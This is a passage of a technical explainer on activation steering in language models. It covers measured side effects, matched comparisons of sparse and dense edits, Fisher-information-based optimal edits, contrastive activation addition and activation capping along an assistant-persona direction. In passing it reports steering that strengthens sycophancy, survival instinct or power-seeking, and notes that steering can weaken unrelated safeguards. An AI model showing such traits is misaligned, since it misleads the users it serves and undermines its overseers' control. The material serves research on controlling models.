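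They call the unintended change entanglement. If $y_d$ is the model's score on dataset $d$ before steering, $y'_d$ is its score afterwards, and $P$ is the set of datasets outside the target, then

$$\mathrm{Entanglement} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{d \in P} (y'_d - y_d)^2}.$$

Squaring gives large changes extra weight. An edit that lowers the score on one of eleven tests by half the range has an entanglement of 0.15, and one that lowers every score by 4.5 points has an entanglement of 0.045, whereas SteerScope's composite was the same for both. But squaring also removes the sign, so an improvement raises entanglement as much as an equal loss does.

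Reasoning changed little, with average entanglement below 2% in every case, so an engineer who checked only reasoning benchmarks would have passed most of these edits. Social behaviours and moral and political judgment changed most, by more than 10% on Llama-3.1-8B and about 5% on the other two models. The social behaviours include sycophancy (agreeing with users uncritically) and prolonging conversations for no reason.

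The direction of the drift was hard to predict. Steering against factual errors moved Gemma-2-2B's political answers to the left and Llama-3.1-8B's to the right. Across the experiments, the shifts ranged from 28% leftward to 25% rightward. On Qwen-2.5-7B, reducing one kind of social bias could make the other kind worse. Steering on a harmless concept can also weaken unrelated safeguards.

In the standard setting, Siu and colleagues discarded any combination of layer and strength whose KL divergence on everyday instructions was above 0.1. Without this filter, steering for refusal or factual errors often became more effective, but entanglement more than doubled in many cases. The filter is useful, but the drift in social behaviour described above occurred with it on, so a low divergence on everyday prompts doesn't show that an edit is free of side effects.

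*Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured how steering each of 67 behaviours changed the others in three open models. In some pairs, strengthening behaviour A also strengthened B, but strengthening B weakened A, so each direction has to be tested separately. Fact editing has an equivalent problem, which researchers check for by asking about neighbouring facts.

### Matched comparisons

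A weak edit scores well on collateral damage because it barely changes the model. SteerScope includes a control that shuffles the training labels before building the steering vector, so the vector has no connection to the concept. On the smaller model, this control raised the concept score by 0.001 and lowered relevance by 0.012 and fluency by 0.004. Judged by damage alone, it would be among the best methods in the study. AUSteer, which edits selected coordinates, did similarly little damage and was equally ineffective.

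A matched comparison avoids this by holding one quantity equal between two edits. The most obvious choice is the target effect. Researchers adjust the strength of each edit until both change the target behaviour by the same amount, and then compare the damage. They can instead hold the edits' relative size equal, and compare both the target effect and the damage.

Researchers can also match the surface by applying both edits in the same places. To match the subspace as well, they limit the distributed edit to directions that the sparse edit could have produced. For an edit to ten neurons, this means replacing the steering vector $\mathbf{v}$ with its projection $P\mathbf{v}$ onto the space spanned by those neurons' output vectors. The ratio $\|P\mathbf{v}\| / \|\mathbf{v}\|$ is the fraction of the vector's length that remains after projection. If it is close to zero, the projected vector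 is hardly the same edit, and the comparison is of little use.

The choice can reverse a ranking, as in the example below, which uses invented numbers. One edit scales ten neurons in a single layer, and the other adds a vector at all 32 layers. The target effect is the drop, in percentage points, in how often the model agrees with false statements. The damage is the number of points lost on a mathematics test. Size is measured as a percentage of the activation vector's length and summed over layers.

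| What is equal | Neuron edit | Vector edit | Smaller loss in mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Size | size 10, effect 10, loss 1 | size 10, effect 40, loss 2 | neuron edit |
| Target effect | size 40, effect 40, loss 4 | size 10, effect 40, loss 2 | vector edit |
| Target effect and surface | size 40, effect 40, loss 4 | size 30, effect 40, loss 6 | neuron edit |

At equal size, the neuron edit does half as much damage as the vector edit but has only a quarter of the effect. When both edits have the same effect, the vector edit does less damage. In the last row, the vector edit acts only at the neurons' layer, where it has to be larger to have the same effect, and the neuron edit does less damage.

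An engineer who just wants to reduce flattery should use the second row, because the engineer is free to edit all 32 layers. The third row is better for judging whether the neurons themselves are the better choice, because it removes the advantage of acting in many places. A full test of sparsity would also match the subspace. The first row is the least useful for choosing an edit, though it shows how much effect each edit has for a given amount of change. Such reversals also occur in practice. In one experiment, Luo and colleagues found that matching the surface turned an apparent advantage for SAE features into a disadvantage.

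Some edits never reach the required target effect at any strength, so they cannot be matched. Others only seem to reach it, because a judge may count a garbled answer as a success. Luo and colleagues therefore count an answer only if it shows the target behaviour and is coherent. The useful strength also varies from prompt to prompt, so two edits that match on average may have very different effects on a particular question.

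Researchers can also hold the damage equal and compare the target effects. Raj does this with random directions as a control for steering vectors. He scales each random direction until it causes the same KL divergence on unrelated prompts as the steering vector, then checks whether it changes the target behaviour as much. If it does, the steering vector's effect could be a result of general disruption. Raj was able to match the KL divergence for 94.7% of the controls he tried.

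## Why changing one thing disturbs others

An edit harms an unrelated ability when it changes something that the ability also uses. An engineer might hope to avoid this by editing only ten neurons, or by adding a steering vector that moves the activations only along the target concept's direction. Whether either method works depends partly on geometry and partly on facts about trained models that only experiments can establish.

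### The argument for sparse edits

The argument for sparse edits is that a behaviour depends on a few units and other abilities do not use them, so changing them does little damage elsewhere. Both premises are empirical and may hold for one behaviour but fail for another.

Some behaviours do seem to depend on few units. Arora and colleagues found that about 200 feed-forward neurons were enough for Llama 3.1 8B to choose the right verb form. When they fixed those neurons at their average values and left the others running, the model lost nearly all of its preference for the right form. On questions that require working out a city's state and then that state's capital, they found small sets of neurons that encode the state, and changing these neurons changed the answer. But these tasks are narrow. Flattery occurs in many kinds of text and may well depend on more units.

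There is less reason to think that other abilities don't use those units. Ernst and colleagues built edits that make Gemma-2-9B bring a given concept into its answers, each changing 256 coordinates of attention-head outputs. They examined 150 edits that worked, for concepts ranging from grammatical patterns to broad topics, and 81 coordinates appeared in more than 80% of them. On average, these shared coordinates made up at least a quarter of each edit. Ernst et al. suggest that they help the model express concepts in general. The overlap doesn't prove that mathematics or factual recall uses them too, but it weakens the assumption that a unit chosen for one concept serves only that concept.

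Changing only a few units can also make a model collapse. Qin, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Achilles' Heel of LLMs*, looked for the smallest set of units whose removal has this effect. They added noise to the input, ranked units by how much their activations changed, and then set the top units to zero one after another. In Gemma-7B, removing three units raised perplexity on encyclopaedia text from 10 to about 6 × 10²¹. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, removing five raised it from 11 to about 1.5 million. Qin et al. call these units neurons, but they count about 226 million of them in this Llama model, roughly 500 times its number of feed-forward neurons. They were searching for the worst cases, so a typical small edit is far safer.

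Feng and colleagues give a different argument for sparse edits. They call edits to whole blocks "coarse, inefficient, and intrusive" because each coordinate of a block's activations promotes its own set of tokens. On one yes-or-no question whose answer was "yes", strengthening one coordinate of an attention head's output promoted "yes", but strengthening either of two others in the same head promoted wrong or irrelevant tokens. Strengthening the whole head also strengthens those two coordinates.

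This is a good argument against treating all coordinates alike, but not against changing all of them. A dense edit can strengthen the helpful coordinates and weaken the harmful ones. It can also give any coordinate a weight of zero, so every sparse edit is a special case of a dense one. The best dense edit on a given surface therefore can't be worse than the best sparse one. If sparse edits do better in practice, it must be because engineers don't know the best weights.

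### The argument for directional edits

The argument for directional edits depends on four empirical assumptions. The first three are that the model represents the concept as a direction, that the engineer can estimate this direction, and that other features overlap with it only slightly. If these three hold, a small push along the direction achieves the target effect and barely changes anything else. The fourth, less obvious assumption is that a push of a given length does the same damage in every direction.

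*Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) describes the evidence that concepts correspond to directions as overwhelming, but warns that estimates of those directions may be contaminated. A steering vector usually comes from two sets of example texts, with and without the concept, and anything else that differs between the two sets can end up in the vector. For example, if a vector is meant to capture contradicting the user, and the texts that do so are also ruder, the vector will contain some rudeness.

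Features can also overlap because the concepts they represent are related, not only because the model has limited space. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) distinguishes this structural interference from incidental interference. Suppose disagreement and rudeness overlap because they often occur together in human writing. Then steering the model toward disagreement would also make it ruder, even if the disagreement direction were estimated perfectly.

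### How much an edit spills over

Suppose later layers read feature $j$ by taking the inner product of the activation vector $\mathbf{x}$ with a direction $\mathbf{f}_j$ of length one. An edit $\boldsymbol{\delta}$ changes the reading to

$$\langle \mathbf{x} + \boldsymbol{\delta},\, \mathbf{f}_j \rangle = \langle \mathbf{x}, \mathbf{f}_j \rangle + \langle \boldsymbol{\delta}, \mathbf{f}_j \rangle.$$

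The last term is the target effect, $\tau = \langle \boldsymbol{\delta}, \mathbf{f}_t \rangle$, for the target feature $t$ and spillover for every other feature.

Now suppose the other features point in random directions in a space of $d$ dimensions. The squares of a unit vector's coordinates sum to one, so by symmetry each square averages $1/d$. The mean squared overlap between a random feature and a coordinate axis is therefore $1/d$. Rotating the space leaves random directions random, so the same is true of any other fixed direction. A coordinate axis is neither safer nor more dangerous than a steering vector of the same length, and the mean squared spillover of any edit is

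$$\mathbb{E}\,\langle \boldsymbol{\delta}, \mathbf{f}_j \rangle^2 = \frac{\|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|^2}{d}.$$

Only the length of the edit matters, so the question is how long an edit has to be to achieve the target effect. An edit along the feature itself needs length $\tau$. If the engineer may change only some coordinates, let $s$ be the share of the feature's squared weight that lies on them, and let $P\mathbf{f}_t$ be the feature with all its other entries set to zero. The shortest edit with the required effect is

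$$\boldsymbol{\delta} = \frac{\tau}{s}\, P\mathbf{f}_t, \qquad \|\boldsymbol{\delta}\|^2 = \frac{\tau^2}{s}.$$

For the same target effect, the restricted edit therefore causes $1/s$ times the mean squared spillover of an edit along the feature. The table gives examples for a stream of 4,096 coordinates and a target effect of 1. A typical coordinate holds 1/4,096 of the feature's squared weight. Typical spillover is the square root of the mean squared spillover.

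| Coordinates the edit may change | Share $s$ | Length of the edit | Typical spillover | Mean squared spillover, relative to an edit along the feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One typical coordinate | 1/4,096 | 64 | 1 | 4,096 |
| 100 typical coordinates | 0.024 | 6.4 | 0.1 | 41 |
| A set that holds half the feature | 0.5 | 1.4 | 0.022 | 2 |
| One coordinate that holds the whole feature | 1 | 1 | 0.016 | 1 |

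An edit to one typical coordinate disturbs every other feature about as much as it changes the target. When $s = 1$, the feature lies along the coordinate axis, so the sparse and directional edits are identical. In this model, then, sparse edits at best match directional ones.

The calculation assumes that the engineer knows the feature's direction. If the estimated direction has cosine $c$ with the true one, the edit has to be $1/c$ times as long to have the same effect on the target, which multiplies the mean squared spillover by $1/c^2$. At a cosine of 0.8, the spillover rises by only 56%, but if the whole error points towards one other feature, such as rudeness, that feature moves by 0.75 for every 1 that the target moves. An error like this therefore tends to cause one large side effect that an average over many tests could hide.

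Random directions may seem a pessimistic assumption, but no arrangement of features does much better on average. For $N$ unit directions in $d$ dimensions, a lower bound that Shi and colleagues review implies a mean squared overlap of at least

$$\frac{N - d}{d\,(N - 1)}.$$

With 65,536 features in 4,096 dimensions, this minimum is 94% of the value for random directions. A model can still keep particular features from overlapping with others. Shi et al. describe a toy model that gives each of the most important features its own dimension, makes less important ones share, and drops the least important. Editing a feature that has its own dimension would cause almost no spillover, but the other features have to share the fewer dimensions that remain.

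Real side effects also depart from this simple model. If pushing along $\mathbf{f}_a$ strengthened behaviour $a$ and later layers read $a$ along the same direction, side effects would be symmetric, because $\langle \mathbf{f}_a, \mathbf{f}_b \rangle = \langle \mathbf{f}_b, \mathbf{f}_a \rangle$. They often aren't. In *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering*, the size of a side effect depended largely on the affected behaviour, and its sign on the pair of behaviours. Some behaviours are therefore probably easier to disturb than others, a difference that unit vectors can't capture.

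Some spillover is harmless. Shi et al. explain that in toy models, a negative bias followed by a nonlinear function can remove small unwanted readings, though it also shrinks the wanted ones. Neurons in later layers could use this to filter out a spillover of 0.016, but not a spillover of 1.

### Why real neurons need not look random

Changing a neuron's activation moves the residual stream along that neuron's output vector, so $s$ here is the squared cosine between the output vector and the target feature. If output vectors were random, $s$ would average 1/4,096, and editing one neuron would be as bad a choice as editing one typical stream coordinate.

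Training can make some neurons much better than that, because the nonlinear function makes features more likely to line up with neurons. Arora and colleagues suggest this is why their sets of neurons were so small.

Scaling a neuron also has no effect where the neuron is inactive. Suppose a neuron has $s = 0.01$ and is active wherever the target behaviour occurs, but on only 1% of ordinary tokens. Where it is active, editing it causes 100 times the mean squared spillover of a perfectly aimed steering vector. The two edits therefore cause equal spillover when averaged over ordinary text.

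Training can also make neurons worse than random as targets for editing. Shi et al. discuss toy models in which random initial weights can place several features on one neuron, and regularisation during training can keep them there, even though the models have enough room for every feature to have its own dimension. Qin et al. found units that are a more extreme problem, because the whole model depends on them. An engineer therefore has to measure how much a neuron affects both the target and everything else to find out whether it is worth editing.

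### The best edit for a given amount of damage

Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CANS*, combine these two measurements in a formula. They multiply the activation of each feed-forward neuron $j$ by $1 + \Delta_j$. They measure the target effect by the log-probability of chosen tokens, such as "unethical" in a reply that refuses a harmful request. For small changes, the gain is approximately $\mathbf{g}^\top \boldsymbol{\Delta}$, where $g_j$ is the rate at which the log-probability rises with neuron $j$'s multiplier.

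To measure damage, they use the KL divergence between the original and edited models on general text. This divergence is zero when $\boldsymbol{\Delta} = 0$ and can't be negative, so the unedited model sits at the bottom of a bowl. The slope is zero there, so for small edits the depth of the bowl depends on its curvature:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} \approx \tfrac{1}{2}\, \boldsymbol{\Delta}^\top F \boldsymbol{\Delta}, \qquad F_{jk} = \mathbb{E}\left[ \frac{\partial \ln p(y)}{\partial \Delta_j}\, \frac{\partial \ln p(y)}{\partial \Delta_k} \right].$$

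Here $y$ is text that the unedited model generates, and the derivatives are evaluated at $\boldsymbol{\Delta} = 0$. $F$ is the Fisher information matrix. Its diagonal entry $F_{jj}$ is large if a slight change to neuron $j$ greatly changes the probability of ordinary text. An off-diagonal entry measures how much changes to two neurons shift those probabilities in the same direction.

Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) show in *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* that, for an edit just before the final matrix, this quantity is half the variance of the changes in the tokens' scores, with each token weighted by its probability. If every score rises equally, the variance is zero and the probabilities stay the same.

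If three tokens have probabilities 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and an edit raises the last token's score by 0.2, half the variance is 0.0018 and the true KL divergence is 0.0019. If the edit raises the score by 2, half the variance is 0.18 but the true divergence is 0.29. The approximation is therefore good for small edits, but Entesari et al. warn that it is not guaranteed to hold for large ones.

With both approximations in hand, the problem is to gain as much as possible within a damage budget $\varepsilon$:

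$$\max_{\boldsymbol{\Delta}} \; \mathbf{g}^\top \boldsymbol{\Delta} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \tfrac{1}{2}\, \boldsymbol{\Delta}^\top F \boldsymbol{\Delta} \le \varepsilon.$$

At the best edit, moving a little of the budget from one neuron to another can't increase the gain. The extra gain from each neuron must then be in the same proportion to the extra damage, so $\mathbf{g} = \mu F \boldsymbol{\Delta}$ for some number $\mu$. Solving for $\boldsymbol{\Delta}$ and spending the whole budget gives

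$$\boldsymbol{\Delta}^* = \sqrt{\frac{2\varepsilon}{\mathbf{g}^\top F^{-1} \mathbf{g}}}\; F^{-1}\mathbf{g}, \qquad \text{gain} = \sqrt{2\varepsilon\; \mathbf{g}^\top F^{-1}\mathbf{g}}.$$

The theorem requires that $\mathbf{g}$ is not zero and that $F$ is positive definite, so that every nonzero edit increases the approximate KL divergence. It gives the exact optimum of the approximate problem. Whether that optimum is a good edit to the real model depends on how accurate the approximations are, how well the chosen tokens represent the behaviour, and how well the KL divergence measures lost abilities.

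If $F$ is diagonal, each neuron's change is proportional to $g_j / F_{jj}$, the benefit of changing it relative to the damage. Suppose a model has four neurons, with $\mathbf{g} = (4, 1, 1, 1)$ and the diagonal of $F$ equal to $(16, 1, 1, 1)$. The first neuron has the largest gradient, but the model's predictions on ordinary text also depend heavily on it. The table compares four edits with the same damage, $\varepsilon = 0.02$.

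| Neurons edited | Change to each multiplier | Gain |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 2.5%, 10%, 10%, 10% | 0.40 |
| The last three | 11.5% each | 0.35 |
| Only the first | 5% | 0.20 |
| Only the second | 20% | 0.20 |

An engineer who edits only the neuron with the largest gradient achieves half the possible gain. Getting the full gain from this neuron alone would require doubling the change, which quadruples the damage. The best edit of all four neurons changes this one the least.

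Sparse edits do better when changing one neuron gives much more gain relative to the damage than changing the others. If $F_{jj} = 1$ for all four neurons, editing only the first achieves 92% of the possible gain. In general, for a diagonal $F$, editing only a given set of neurons does $1/s$ times as much damage as the best edit with the same gain, where $s$ is now the set's share of the total of $g_j^2 / F_{jj}$. The earlier result for random features is the special case where all the $F_{jj}$ are equal and $\mathbf{g}$ is the target feature.

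For a diagonal $F$, the formula leaves a neuron unchanged only if its gradient is exactly zero. The best edit therefore usually changes nearly every neuron, but by very unequal amounts. Wu et al. change nearly all feed-forward neurons, and in their experiments this preserved general ability better than scaling a selected subset by a common factor.

The same reasoning applies to steering vectors. *FishBack* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) derives the vector that produces a given change in a concept while disturbing the model's predictions as little as possible. This vector is proportional to $G^{-1}\mathbf{q}$, where $\mathbf{q}$ is the gradient of the concept and $G$ is the Fisher matrix for the activations at the edited layer. The paper uses an approximate inverse because changing the activations in some directions barely affects the predictions, which makes $G$ nearly singular. Ordinary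 steering corresponds to assuming that equal-sized changes in all directions disturb the predictions equally. LEACE, a concept-erasure method, solves a different least-change problem.

That assumption is false in the models they measured. In GPT-2 Small, the effective number of directions that matter to the output was only 2% to 17% of the stream's 768 dimensions, depending on the layer. But making the assumption does less damage than one might expect. Wang et al. repeated their method as if changes in every direction disturbed the output equally, kept the effect on the target concept the same, and measured the KL divergence over tokens unrelated to the concept. The median increase was a factor of 1.3 in GPT-2 Small, and at early and middle layers it was 1.8 in Llama-3-8B and 2.5 in Qwen3-8B. About three-quarters of the way through the two larger models, the difference was no longer significant.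 The tests covered only three verb inflections, such as "run" to "runs", so the increase may be quite different for behaviours like flattery.

### When a small edit can still win

The formula uses an estimate of $\mathbf{g}$ for every neuron, and each estimate contains some noise. Suppose there are 10,000 neurons, and changing any of them by the same amount does the same damage. One has a true gradient of 10, the others have true gradients of zero, and the estimates are typically off by 0.1. About half the allowed damage then comes from changes caused by noise, and the edit achieves only 71% of the gain that editing the one useful neuron would achieve for the same total damage. Setting small estimates to zero makes the edit better here.

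Errors in $F$ can do more harm, because dividing by an estimate close to zero produces a huge change. Wu et al. therefore add the median of the diagonal entries to each entry. For refusals and toxic language, they also keep every multiplier between 0.25 and 1.75.

The estimate of $F$ also depends on the engineer's choice of reference text. Wu et al. start from encyclopaedia passages, which contain little long division. Changing neurons used only for long division would therefore appear almost harmless, and the formula could change them heavily. The added constant limits this problem but doesn't remove it. By contrast, an edit to ten neurons can directly damage long division only if at least one of them matters for it.

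The formula can fail for large edits because both of its approximations are local. When Wu et al. halved the activations of 8,000 neurons at a time, almost all of their predictions of gain and damage still came within 20% of the measured values. But Qin et al. show that such predictions can fail badly. They asked a 70-billion-parameter model for the capital of France while removing its critical units one at a time. The probability of "Paris" was 0.74 after the first removal, 0.46 after the second and 0.000005 after the third.

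Even without a collapse, curvature in the target effect can favour changing fewer components. Suppose two neurons are identical, and for each one the damage grows with the square of the change and the benefit grows with its cube. For the same total damage, changing both equally gives only 71% of the benefit of changing one.

Interactions between neurons are the hardest problem. Wu et al. keep only the diagonal of $F$ and acknowledge that this leaves out how neurons act together. The full matrix for the 458,752 feed-forward neurons of Llama 3 8B would have about 105 billion distinct entries.

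The missing off-diagonal entries can favour either sparse or dense edits. Suppose two neurons each have a gradient of 1 and a diagonal entry of 1. If their side effects are nearly the same, with an off-diagonal entry of 0.9, the best edit to both gains only 3% more than an edit to one for the same total damage, so a sparse edit loses little. If their side effects nearly cancel, with an off-diagonal entry of −0.9, the best edit to both gains about 4.5 times as much as an edit to one.

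Ernst and colleagues also found strong interactions in the target effect. They studied English-to-French translation in Llama 3.2 3B and tested coordinates from the 16 with the highest predicted benefit. Changing some of these coordinates made the correct word less likely. When they changed coordinates in pairs, the best result required a different strength for each coordinate.

The method therefore re-estimates the effects after each step of its search. On six tasks, such as naming a country's capital, edits to 64 coordinates in this model averaged 89% accuracy, and edits to as many coordinates as there are in the stream averaged 90%. Without the repeated estimates, the figures were 66% and 84%. These results cover only the target effect, but they suggest that a small set can achieve most of it if the search accounts for interactions. Interactions are much easier to account for in a small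 set. The full Fisher matrix for 64 units has only 2,080 distinct entries, so an engineer could estimate the joint damage directly instead of ignoring it.

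## Adding a direction to the residual stream

In contrastive activation addition (CAA), the standard way to steer a model with a direction, an engineer estimates one direction from pairs of example answers and adds a multiple of it to the residual stream. CAA doesn't involve measuring how much each neuron or direction matters to the model's other abilities, which is necessary to compute the best edit.

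### From paired answers to a steering vector

Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023), in *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, introduced the method and built vectors for seven behaviours. To build one for sycophancy, an engineer collects a few hundred questions with two answer options, (A) and (B), one of which agrees with an opinion the user has just expressed. The engineer runs the model on each question twice, once with the letter of the agreeing option at the end and once with the other letter. Both times, the engineer records the residual stream at that letter after layer $\ell$. If $\mathbf{h}_i^+$ and $\mathbf{h}_i^-$ are the two recordings for question $i$, the steering vector is their mean difference:

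$$\mathbf{v} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left(\mathbf{h}_i^+ - \mathbf{h}_i^-\right).$$

The two texts in a pair differ only in the last letter, so the question's topic and wording cancel. Each letter has to be the agreeing option about half the time, because if the agreeing option were always (A), the vector would also encode the difference between "A" and "B".

To choose the layer, Panickssery and colleagues tried every layer with strengths of −1 and 1 on new questions and kept the one with the largest effect. In Llama 2 7B Chat, which has 32 layers, this was around layer 13. While the model writes its answer, the engineer then replaces the stream after that layer with

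$$\mathbf{h}'_t = \mathbf{h}_t + \alpha \mathbf{v}$$

at every token position $t$ after the user's prompt. Asked about eating only dessert for every meal, this model called it a great idea at $\alpha = 2$ and advised against it at $\alpha = -2$.

CAA is the simplest distributed edit, because it adds the same dense vector regardless of the text's content. *GAPS* (2026) calls methods of this kind "unconditional and dense". CAA also takes little compute. Building a vector for the 7B model took less than five minutes on one GPU and required no training. Researchers therefore often use CAA as the baseline when they test edits to neurons or SAE features.

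Panickssery and colleagues reported that CAA barely affected general knowledge, but their test was weak. They gave Llama 2 13B Chat 570 MMLU questions, cut to two options each, and recorded the average probability of the correct option. It was 0.63 without steering and between 0.57 and 0.65 with it. Guessing scores 0.5 on this test, so subtracting the hallucination vector, which lowered the average to 0.57, removed nearly half of the model's margin over guessing. They also had to limit the steering strength because stronger steering visibly degraded the text.

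### The usable range of strengths

In November 2026, Raj ran a more careful test on Llama 2 7B Chat, Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Mistral 7B Instruct and Qwen2.5 7B Instruct. He used the same seven behaviours: sycophancy, refusal, hallucination, corrigibility (accepting correction or shutdown), survival instinct, preference for immediate rewards, and coordination with other AI systems. For each behaviour, he picked a layer based only on its effect on that behaviour, then tried nine strengths from −2 to 2.

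He kept the strength that had the largest effect without lowering accuracy by more than a set limit of 1, 3 or 5 percentage points. The limit applied separately to MMLU, ARC-Challenge (school science questions) and HellaSwag (choosing the likeliest continuation of a text). Then he tested the edits on new questions without changing any of his choices.

The effect on behaviour held up well on new questions. Raj measured it as the change in the probability of the intended answer. Over 109 edits, this change averaged 0.124 on new questions and 0.125 on the questions he had used to choose the strengths. He compared each edit with three kinds of control, using 20 of each. The last column shows how often the real vector's gain exceeded the 97.5th percentile of its controls.

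| Control | What it holds equal | Mean gain in each model | Edits that beat the control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random direction | length of the vector | −0.001 to 0.004 | 96% |
| CAA with shuffled labels | length and example texts | −0.011 to 0.009 | 72% |
| Rescaled random direction | KL divergence on unrelated prompts | 0.000 to 0.014 | 84% |

The near-zero means are weaker evidence than they look. A random direction is as likely to weaken a behaviour as to strengthen it, so large effects could cancel in the average. This cancelling doesn't affect the last column, where CAA still does better than the controls. The shuffled vectors do best of the three controls, probably because they are still differences between the two kinds of answer and can point partly along the true direction. The third control is the most useful because it shows that disrupting the model equally on other prompts doesn't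 usually produce the same effect.

Capability was harder to preserve. With the 1-point budget, Raj found no useful strength for 32 of the 56 combinations of model, behaviour and direction of change. Of the other 24 edits, 23 still changed the behaviour on new questions, but only 9 also stayed within the budget on those questions. With the 3-point budget, 40 of 55 edits passed both tests, and with the 5-point budget, 43 of 56 did.

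Raj acknowledges that some edits may fail the 1-point budget because of noise, since he required the lower end of a 95% confidence interval to stay within it. If an edit changes whether the model is right on 5% of 1,500 questions, half for the better and half for the worse, the interval extends 1.1 points on either side of zero. The edit then fails even though overall accuracy didn't change.

But the budget also missed damage on tests that Raj had not used to choose the strengths. On average, the edits he selected with the 3-point budget raised perplexity on encyclopaedia text by 6.6% and lowered accuracy on GSM8K, the school mathematics test, by 10.2 points. The average GSM8K loss is more trustworthy than the individual results, because the sample had only 64 questions and the loss was distinguishable from zero for just 14 of the 56 edits.

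Both losses tended to be larger for stronger edits. Raj measured strength as the length of the added vector relative to the usual length of the residual stream. Strength had a rank correlation of 0.82 with the rise in log perplexity and 0.57 with the loss on GSM8K. These correlations are across different edits, so they partly reflect differences between models and behaviours. Llama 3.1 also sometimes wrote answers that had not ended even by a limit of 4,096 tokens. Raj left these answers out when scoring free-form answers, so the scores omit some of the worst damage.

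### Activations outside their usual range

Overlap between directions may cause damage, but it doesn't predict the damage well. Raj steered each of seven behaviours with a vector a fifth as long as a typical activation and measured the effect on the other six. The cosine between the steered behaviour's vector and another behaviour's vector had a rank correlation of 0.29 with the change in that other behaviour. When he ignored the signs of both the cosine and the change, the correlation fell to 0.04. The cosine therefore weakly predicts which way another behaviour will move, but barely predicts how far.

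A second explanation is that steering produces activations that later layers never received in training and can't process properly. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) lists this as a hypothesis alongside overlap, and notes that both risks grow with the size of the edit.

*Why Steering Works* (Xu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) expresses the idea as a formula. It uses prompts with two opposite answers, such as a favourable and an unfavourable restaurant review. The ratio of the answers' probabilities shows which one the model prefers. Their sum measures competence, meaning whether the model can still do the task, because a badly disrupted model gives little probability to either answer. In Gemma-2-9B-IT and Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct, preference changed roughly in proportion to the strength $m$ and then levelled off. Competence peaked near $m = 0$ and fell on both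 sides.

They explain the fall with a factor for how well later layers can process the shifted activation:

$$D(m) = \left(1 + \frac{(m - m_0)^2}{L}\right)^{-p}.$$

Here $m_0$ is the strength at which the activation is closest to its usual region, $L$ sets how far the activation can move before the model starts to fail, and $p$ sets how quickly the model then fails. With $m_0 = 0$, $L = 4$ and $p = 1$, the factor is 0.8 at strength 1, 0.5 at strength 2 and 0.2 at strength 4.

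Curves based on this factor fit the competence scores with $R^2$ of at least 0.96, but this is only modest support for the explanation. The formula has separate parameters for positive and negative strengths, the distance from the usual region is inferred rather than measured, and many other mechanisms could produce a curve with a single peak. Fine-tuning one matrix produced curves of the same shape, which suggests that the loss of competence comes from moving activations a long way, regardless of the method used to move them.

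In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) measured how far effective edits move a model's activations. They used function vectors, which average the outputs of a few attention heads over prompts that demonstrate a task. One vector made a Qwen model put verbs into the past tense, and another made a Llama model translate from English to Spanish. They compared each vector with the change that occurs naturally at the same layer when the prompt's examples demonstrate the task correctly instead of being scrambled.

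The effective vectors were 77 times as long as this natural change in Qwen and 26 times as long in Llama. The vectors had almost no effect when Shih and colleagues shrank them to the natural size. So steering can work without recreating the state the model normally reaches at that layer. The study tested only one task per model and didn't measure lost abilities, so it shows that effective edits can be unnaturally large, but not that their size causes the damage.

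### Capping a personality direction

If leaving the usual range causes the damage, an edit that only pulls activations back into that range should do little harm. Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) tested such an edit in *The Assistant Axis*, a study with several co-authors from Anthropic. They recorded activations while models answered questions in 275 roles, such as a bard, a ghost or a consultant. They then subtracted the average activations for these roles from the average for the model's default assistant character. The resulting direction tracks how closely the model keeps to that character, which it can lose in emotional conversations or when a user asks it to play a villain.

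Their edit, activation capping, changes the stream only if its component along this direction is below a threshold $\tau$:

$$\mathbf{h}' = \mathbf{h} - \mathbf{v} \cdot \min(\mathbf{h} \cdot \mathbf{v} - \tau,\ 0),$$

where $\mathbf{v}$ has length one. If $\tau = 5$ and the component is 3, the edit adds $2\mathbf{v}$. If the component is 7, the edit does nothing. Lu and colleagues set $\tau$ at the 25th percentile of the values they had recorded, which is close to the average for ordinary assistant answers. They capped 8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B.

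Capping cut the rate of harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that used a role to draw them out. The models did about as well as before on IFEval, GSM8K, MMLU-Pro (a harder version of MMLU) and EQ-Bench, a test of emotional intelligence. This is the best result for a personality direction among these studies, and it fits the idea that keeping activations in their usual range limits damage. But Lu and colleagues used scores on these same benchmarks to choose the layers and the threshold, and Raj's results show that a loss can appear on tests that weren't used to choose the settings.

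Steering with other personality directions has done more damage. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) steered Llama 3.3 70B towards honesty or compassion with three methods. The mildest kept the MMLU score within about 3 points of the unsteered model's. The second lowered it by 4 points when steering for compassion but 16 for honesty, because activations on neutral text were already on the wrong side of the method's honesty threshold and it pushed them too hard. The third lowered it by about 7 points for compassion and 13 for honesty. A threshold therefore protects other abilities only if activations on ordinary text mostly fall on the right side of it.

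### Attention to the wrong tokens

Steering can also change which tokens the attention heads read from. Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik (2026), in *Don't Lose Focus*, studied this in a related edit that adds a vector to a head's queries instead of to the residual stream. A head scores each earlier token $j$ by the inner product of the current query with that token's key $\mathbf{k}_j$, and the softmax function turns the scores into attention weights. Adding $\lambda \mathbf{r}$ to the query changes the gap between the scores of tokens $a$ and $b$ by

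$$\frac{\lambda}{\sqrt{d'}}\, \mathbf{r} \cdot (\mathbf{k}_a - \mathbf{k}_b),$$

where $d'$ is the number of coordinates in the query. Suppose a head gives 90% of its attention to the price in a word problem and 10% to a filler word. If steering moves the gap by 2 in favour of the filler word, the price gets only 55%. In one of their examples, a model steered towards power-seeking complained that the problem didn't give the cost of a pizza, although it did.

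In prompts of about 250 tokens, fewer than 30 tokens typically received 80% of a head's attention. Luo and colleagues call these the focus tokens and the others the tail. As steering became stronger, more attention shifted from the focus tokens to the tail. An edit to the queries can act only by changing attention, so preventing every such change would also prevent the steering. Removing even the few directions that accounted for 20% of the variation in the keys nearly eliminated the steering effect.

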